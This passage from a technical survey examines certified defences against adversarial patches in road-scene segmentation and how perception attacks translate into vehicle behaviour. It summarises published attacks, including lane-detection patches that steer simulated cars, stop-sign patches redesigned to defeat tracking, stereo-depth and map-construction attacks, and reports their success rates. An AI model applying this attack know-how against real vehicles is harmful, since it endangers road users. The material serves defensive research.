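Six votes out of seven would not be enough. If one copy already votes for sidewalk and the patch changes three of the six road votes to sidewalk, sidewalk wins four to three. Using more copies could allow one dissenting vote. With nine copies and T = 3, for example, a vote of eight to one becomes five to four at worst. But each copy would then show only a ninth of the image, and Yatsura and colleagues' theorem certifies only pixels with a unanimous vote.

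### Why small objects lose the vote

The proof holds for anything that fits in the rectangle, which may include a pedestrian. For a camera with a focal length of 2,260 pixels, a person 0.6 metres wide spans less than 145 pixels beyond about 9 metres. In the five-copy layout, at least three copies hide this person completely, leaving the inpainting network with no evidence that anyone was there. If it fills the gap with empty road in all three, the vote labels the person as road, even with no patch in the scene.

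The measured scores fit this explanation. For BEiT-B, a vision transformer, Yatsura and colleagues report that voting lowers mean recall (the same metric as mAcc) on clean images from 64% to 30% over all classes. Over the "big" classes, which on average fill more than a fifth of the images they appear in, mean recall falls only from 71% to 61%. Yatsura and colleagues point to a different difficulty with small objects: a patch can cover them completely. That is a problem for any defence, but voting can remove small objects even when nothing covers them.

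### Detection by disagreement

Detection needs much less masking. Each copy hides a single column, and the columns overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a patch W′ pixels wide, masks of width W″ achieve this if each starts W″ − W′ + 1 pixels after the previous one. A 1% patch with the poster's proportions would be about 205 pixels wide on a Cityscapes-sized image. Masks 300 pixels wide would start every 96 pixels, so the method would need 20 masks. Masks 400 pixels wide would reduce this to 10, but each would hide about a fifth of the image.

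The car keeps the network's ordinary output, so accuracy on clean images doesn't change. The method raises an alarm at a pixel if the label from any copy differs from that output. Suppose the network labels a pixel as road on the clean image and on all 20 copies, and a patch then changes the ordinary output to sidewalk. The copy that hides the patch is the same as before, so its label is still road, and the mismatch raises the alarm.

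A small object, such as a distant pedestrian, causes a false alarm in the same way. At least one copy hides the pedestrian completely, and that copy's segmentation differs from the output unless the inpainting network fills in a person there.

While driving, the car also cannot tell which pixels the guarantee covers. The guarantee holds only for pixels where every copy agreed on the clean image, and if there is a patch in the scene, the car has no clean image to check. For example, the copy that hides the patch might mislabel a road pixel as sidewalk. If the patch then changes the pixel's label to sidewalk in the output and all the other copies, they all agree and the alarm does not go off.

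Recovery doesn't have this gap. If all the votes agree on the image the car sees, no change within a patch-sized rectangle can alter the result. Removing the patch would be such a change, so the label must be the one the clean image would have received.

### How much of an image the method certifies

Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K and COCO-Stuff-10K, two general photo datasets with 150 and 171 classes, but not on a driving dataset. The table gives results for the column layouts, with a 0.5% patch for recovery and a 1% patch for detection. A pixel counts as certified only if its label is also correct. Detection leaves the normal mIoU unchanged.

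| Network and dataset | Normal mIoU | mIoU with recovery | Certified by recovery | Certified by detection | False alarms in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-B, ADE20K | 0.53 | 0.25 | 46% | 64% | 20% |
| Swin-B, ADE20K | 0.48 | 0.22 | 46% | 61% | 20% |
| PSPNet, ADE20K | 0.44 | 0.19 | 45% | 61% | 20% |
| PSPNet, COCO-Stuff | 0.38 | 0.22 | 30% | 47% | 21% |
| DeepLabv3, COCO-Stuff | 0.38 | 0.23 | 29% | 47% | 22% |

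Recovery lowers mIoU by 0.15 to 0.28 even when no patch is in view. On Cityscapes, the largest optimised patch lowered ICNet's mIoU by 0.35, so the loss from this defence on clean images is not far below the loss from a severe attack.

The false-alarm rate appears to be higher than reported. The paper defines it as a share of correctly labelled pixels, but for BEiT-B, the false-alarm rate and the certified share add up to 83.6% whether the masks are columns or rows. This suggests that both figures are shares of all pixels, and that 83.6% is the network's ordinary accuracy. If so, about 24% of the correctly labelled pixels set off an alarm on a clean image. A car could not treat each of these alarms as an attack, though it might treat the affected pixels as unknown.

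The certified share can also mislead without the mIoU. For comparison, Yatsura and colleagues adapted *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, an earlier voting method for classifiers that shows the network one narrow strip of the image at a time. Without inpainting, this adaptation certified 28% of pixels but had an mIoU of 0.004. The network labelled the black areas outside the strip as wall, and since many ADE20K scenes contain walls, a large share of the pixels were certified and correct by accident.

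The method relies on inpainting because segmentation needs a label for every pixel, including the hidden ones. On 200 ADE20K images, replacing the inpainting with solid black cut the share certified by detection from 63% to 21%. A weaker inpainting network lowered the share certified by recovery from 47% to 32%, so a better one may raise it. ZITS was trained on images of only 256 by 256 pixels, and a network trained on street scenes might work better for driving.

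The paper reports certified recall, the share of a class's true pixels that the network is guaranteed to find whatever patch is used. With recovery, BEiT-B's certified recall averages 41% over the big classes and 13% over all classes. The paper mentions road as an example of a big class, but neither of its class lists includes it, so these averages aren't direct evidence about road.

The paper gives no certified mIoU, because a patch could make the model assign any class to any uncertified pixel. Even if every road pixel had a certificate, a patch might still make the model label uncertified sidewalk pixels as road.

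### Using the method on a moving car

Certifying the 2,000 ADE20K validation images with BEiT-B on five V100 graphics cards in parallel took about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection. That is 2.2 and 3.6 seconds per image, while a camera running at 30 frames per second produces a new image every 0.033 seconds. A faster segmentation network would reduce only part of the delay, because each copy of the image must also pass through the inpainting network, which Yatsura and colleagues estimate takes about as much computation as a typical segmentation pass. They note that the copies can be processed independently, so enough hardware could cut the delay to about one inpainting pass and one segmentation pass. For recovery, that would mean running five instances of both networks at once for each camera.

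The assumed patch size is a bigger problem, because a poster takes up more of the image as the car approaches. With the 2,260-pixel focal length, the two-metre Pisa poster would cover more than 0.5% of the image within about 30 metres and more than 1% within about 22 metres. The certificate would then no longer apply at close range, where the real poster had its strongest effect. The patches that damaged real-time networks on Cityscapes photographs covered at least 1.9% of the image. Yatsura and colleagues tested larger patches on 200 images. Detection still certified a large share of pixels with a 5% patch, while the recovery results gradually worsened as patch size increased to 2%.

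The rectangular shape is less of a restriction. The guarantee still covers a billboard seen at an angle if it fits inside the rectangle, because the attacker may leave the remaining pixels unchanged. When the defence uses columns, the proof depends only on the patch's width, so the guarantee also covers a patch as tall as the image.

A second billboard breaks the standard certificate. For N patches, the condition becomes

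K ≥ 2NT + 1,

so two patches require at least nine copies in the column layout, each showing about a ninth of the scene. In a two-patch test with BEiT-B on ADE20K, Yatsura and colleagues certified 42% of pixels, at an mIoU of 0.20, but each patch covered only 0.1% of the image. *ViP* extended certified detection to two patches for image classifiers.

### Faster certificates

Much of the work on speed has also been on classifiers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, put the cost of many certified defences at 10 to 100 times that of an undefended model. A cheaper approach limits the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence each internal feature. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide, and neighbouring features s pixels apart, the patch can reach at most

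⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features in a row. With p = 200, r = 33 and s = 8, that is 29 of the 256 features across a Cityscapes image. The network can then run once, and a cheap final step limits the influence of the corrupted features. PatchCURE combines a first stage of this kind with repeated passes through a second stage, and its fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended classifier.

This would be hard to apply to the real-time road networks. The whole-image averaging in ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet makes r as wide as the image, and dropping it would remove much of the context they use. PatchGuard, an early classifier with small receptive fields, reached only 54.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, where ordinary classifiers exceed 80%.

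Newer methods improve other aspects of certification. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the growth in the number of masked images needed from quadratic, as in the older PatchCleanser, to linear. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images whose masked copies get different predictions, for which Demasked Smoothing gives no guarantee. *MRCert* (2026) certifies inputs that may already contain a patch. All three methods give one label to a whole image, so adapting them to segmentation would again require labels for the hidden pixels.

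The classifier result closest to driving concerns traffic signs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of sign images with a normally trained network, because a single mask could hide the central symbol. Training the network on masked signs raised this to 60.0%, although certifying each image still took 666 passes through the network. Yatsura and colleagues used networks without such training, so training a road network on inpainted copies might raise its certified share too, although it could not recover a pedestrian whom the mask had hidden completely.

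*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast certification method, tested on Cityscapes, for faint changes anywhere in the image rather than for patches. It uses a network whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input. The network segments and certifies a 1024 by 1024 image in one pass, which takes about 0.1 seconds. The certificate guarantees that at least 77% of pixels keep a correct label for changes up to a size of 0.17, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. A patch of 200 by 400 pixels that changes each of its 240,000 colour values by 0.3 makes a change of size 147, more than 800 times that limit.

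## Whether segmentation errors change how a vehicle drives

A patch endangers people only if the segmentation errors it causes change what the vehicle does. Whether they do depends on which pixels are misclassified, how long the errors last, and how the planner responds, and mIoU reflects little of this.

A harmless segmentation error can lower IoU more than one that hides a pedestrian. Suppose a test set has 500 street images, with an average of 80,000 sky pixels and 25,000 pedestrian pixels in each, and the network labels all of them correctly. A patch then makes the network label 80,000 sky pixels in one image as building. In another image, it makes the network miss a pedestrian 30 metres away, who fills about 4,800 pixels for a camera with a focal length of 2,260 pixels. The first error lowers the IoU for sky by 0.002, about five times as much as the second lowers the IoU for pedestrians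 (0.0004).

How long a segmentation error lasts also affects whether the car can stop in time. A car at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 3.4 m/s², and 16 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time with the gentler braking once the model fails to detect them for just over a tenth of a second. With the harder braking, the model could fail to detect them for a full second and the car could still stop.

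Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, propose a score that depends on where the errors are. It can ignore errors outside the area that matters for driving, and it ignores those along the edges of objects, where the planner's safety margin should absorb them. It then scans the image for dense clusters of wrong pixels. In one of their examples, 8 wrong pixels in a 5 by 5 window exceed the allowed density of 0.2, so the image counts as unsafe. *IDD-AW* (2023) proposes a "safe mIoU" that treats classes such as pedestrians and vehicles specially, and in its example images this score is more than 20% below the ordinary mIoU. Both scores would be more informative about a patch than mIoU, but neither measures how the vehicle drives.

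### Lane centring, the nearest test

No published study appears to have traced the effect of an adversarial patch from road-scene segmentation through a planner to steering and braking. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) noted that most attacks considered a single component and that nobody had yet studied whether their effects propagate to later stages.

The nearest evidence comes from lane detection. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, tested four lane detectors, including SCNN, a segmentation network that decides whether each pixel belongs to a lane line. They connected the detectors to the steering software of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and simulated the car's path on 20 recorded highway drives. The patch covered 5.4 by 36 metres of road. An attack succeeded if the car moved more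 than 0.735 metres from its unattacked path within 2.5 seconds, enough for a car in the centre of the lane to touch the lane line.

With full access to SCNN, the attack pushed the car in the chosen direction in 78% of cases, and in either direction in 98%. Wrong labels from a segmentation network can therefore steer a simulated car out of its lane. But the patch had seven times the area of the CARLA billboards and lay on the surface the network had to label. The simulation was also unreliable before any attack, since SCNN's path differed from the human driver's by more than 0.735 metres in 30% of cases. The main results don't include an unoptimised patch.

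*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), which introduced this kind of patch, reports a more severe outcome. In a driving simulator, a 70-metre patch made a car with a lane-centring system hit a barrier or a truck from all 18 starting positions.

In a follow-up, *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) tested whether accuracy on images predicts how well the car stays in its lane. Under attack, SCNN was the most accurate of the four detectors, at 0.68, and the car's maximum deviation averaged 0.48 metres. PolyLaneNet's accuracy was only 0.59, but the average maximum deviation was smaller, at 0.38 metres. Across 100 attacked scenes, accuracy and deviation were weakly correlated for every detector, with coefficients from −0.27 to 0.08.

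Without an attack, the correlation between accuracy and deviation was between −0.57 and −0.65. A useful accuracy score should correlate negatively with deviation, since larger deviations are worse, so Sato and Chen seem wrong to interpret this as a sign that accuracy is misleading. The weak correlations under attack are better evidence for their argument.

### Stop signs and the braking distance

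In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied how errors in object detection, rather than segmentation, affect a car's braking. They printed stop signs carrying patches from earlier studies and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance, then reproduced those detection rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system, and standard controllers.

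The patches hid the sign in up to 71% of frames on average, yet the car never ran past the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The detectors usually found the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, and the tracker then kept the detection. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and with one patch the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

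The 71% is also misleading because it averages the miss rate over nine distance ranges, and that detector, YOLOv2, never found even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. The clean sign's average miss rate over the same ranges was 66%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, optimising each patch only for distances between the car's minimum braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector could find the sign. Within that range, they gave more weight to views in which the sign was small and distant, because an approaching camera records more of them. The table gives the share of frames in this range in which the detector missed the sign. RP2 and FTE are the earlier attacks, which caused no violations at these speeds.

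| Attack and detector | Missed, original patch | Missed, redesigned patch | Runs past the stop line, redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 33% | 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 34% | 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 27% | 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% needed an extra smoothness term. Each violation figure comes from only 10 runs, but the pattern is clear. Tracking stopped the earlier attacks because they failed at the distances that mattered, and an attacker who plans for those distances can defeat tracking.

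With a tracker, the outcome changes abruptly as the miss rate rises. Apollo's settings make the tracker drop an object after six missed frames in a row. If misses are independent, the probability of missing a particular six frames in a row is 0.1% at a miss rate of 33% and 37% at a rate of 85%. Real misses probably cluster, because consecutive frames look alike. The simulator dropped detections at random within each distance range, so it may have underestimated the effect of the original patches.

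The same team tested a T-shirt patch that hides a pedestrian from detectors. The original version led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs and the redesigned one in 82%. The team reported no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so the detectors' limited range may have caused some of these collisions.

### Signs on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested patches made on public models against the sign recognition in four cars from 2023 and 2024. They listed five car models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but didn't reveal which one they left out. They drove at 5 mph towards stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park and checked whether the dashboard showed the sign.

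Of 30 combinations of attack, public model, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unseen models.

Wang and colleagues think one major reason is a feature they call spatial memorization. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. If a patch has a 50% chance of success at each of ten independent moments, it hides a real sign 0.1% of the time but creates a false one 99.9% of the time.

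Memorization can't explain the whole result. The one car that didn't memorize stop signs resisted every attack, while the only car that the patches fooled did memorize them. Poor transfer is probably the larger cause. The low speed also gave the cars more chances to detect the sign, because covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that commercial systems can be fooled too, with attacks that worked consistently on one car's system in real driving conditions. But an attack's success on public models poorly predicts its success on a particular car.

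### A half-second false obstacle

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. The nearer the point, the larger the shift between the images:

Z = f · B / d,

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.12 metres, an object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If the object carries a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, a shift of 16 pixels may match just as well, and the camera would then place the object at 7.5 metres.

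Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used repeating patterns to make one commercial stereo camera place obstacles up to 12 metres too close or 20 metres too far away. In a real-world driving test, a half-second exposure was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack was feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle and ran its real-vehicle tests at a controlled facility (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026).

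This attack targets depth estimation and doesn't need an optimised patch, but it shows that a brief perception error can make a vehicle brake. The stop-sign attacks had to hide a real object long enough for the tracker to lose it, whereas a false obstacle only has to last until the tracker accepts it. The trackers in the stop-sign study accept an object after three or four consecutive detections, and half a second at 20 frames per second is ten frames. The manhole patch of Suryanto and colleagues affected segmentation for only about 0.16 seconds at 50 km/h, or three frames.

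A segmentation patch can therefore probably cause a dangerous manoeuvre more easily by creating a false obstacle than by hiding a real one, since sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Hiding an object can also affect path planning. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a camouflage texture on an object caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full perception system, though again by corrupting depth estimates.

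### What tracking, lidar and maps would miss

Tracking helps most when errors come and go between frames. It does little if a patch hides a pedestrian from the first frame, because the tracker has no earlier detection to keep. It can also preserve a false obstacle after the patch has left the view. A segmentation network outputs labelled pixels, so the software must group the pixels into objects before tracking them. Smoothing road labels over several frames would remove brief errors, but not errors caused by a patch on a billboard that stays in view.

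Lidar measures distance with laser light, so a pedestrian whom the camera network labels as road would still appear in the lidar data as a solid, upright object. Sato and Chen suggested combining cameras with lidar and detailed maps as a defence, which they described as common in robotaxis such as Waymo's but too costly for ordinary cars at the time. Lidar would help less with errors about flat surfaces, because road and sidewalk may differ only by a low kerb and a painted line has no height. The benefit also depends on how the software combines the sensors. The models tested against the stereo attack included one that fuses stereo images with lidar, and the University of Florida reports the same underlying weakness across the sensors, algorithms and models tested.

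A stored map could reveal that an area the model labels as sidewalk is really a traffic lane, but it can't show a pedestrian who has just stepped out. A map that the car builds from its own cameras as it drives is not an independent check. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked such maps with a roadside patch or flashlight in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*. The attacks exploited the models' tendency to draw both sides of the road alike, which can make a fork appear on the map as a straight road. On recorded drives, up to 44% of the targeted routes became unreachable, and up to 27% of planned paths crossed a real road boundary. The team also produced the mapping errors on a test vehicle in five real scenes.

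Both models were weak at forks and merges even without an attack. One drew a symmetric road in 31 of 100 asymmetric scenes and the other in 60. An attack at a single point can fail, according to *TwinIR* (2026), because the boundary on the other side preserves the shape of the road. Attacking two points instead of one raised the rate of unsafe paths by 3 to 8 percentage points.

### Whether current cars still use segmentation

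Public evidence doesn't show whether cars on sale in 2026 run a separate segmentation network. In 2021 Sato and Chen cited a reverse-engineering study that found lane-line segmentation in a Tesla Model S. Cheng and colleagues, two of whom worked for the car-parts supplier Denso, wrote that year that segmentation could be found in systems for detecting free space and road boundaries. Neither source describes current products, and most commercial driving software is closed.

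Recent research suggests that driving systems are moving away from separate pixel maps. According to Lou and colleagues, companies including Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto have adopted online map construction. Early versions segmented a bird's-eye view of the road, but newer ones predict lane lines and boundaries directly as lists of points. Segmentation may also be used only during training. *PLOP* (2020) trained a planner with segmentation as an additional task, and the planner drove worse without it. A patch aimed at such a system would have to change the planned path, not just the pixel labels.

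Patches can also affect planners that turn camera images directly into a path. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a 100% attack success rate against four such planners on one recorded drive. A random patch also scored 100% on one of the four, although it didn't change the collision rate, so the success measure is crude. Across all the drives tested, the optimised patch reduced one planner's performance by at most 3.3%.

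Nobody appears to have documented a malicious patch attack on a segmentation model on a public road. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) found few physical attacks on segmentation. The closest case is still the Pisa poster, which researchers used to change a network's labels on recorded video. Their test did not control a car.
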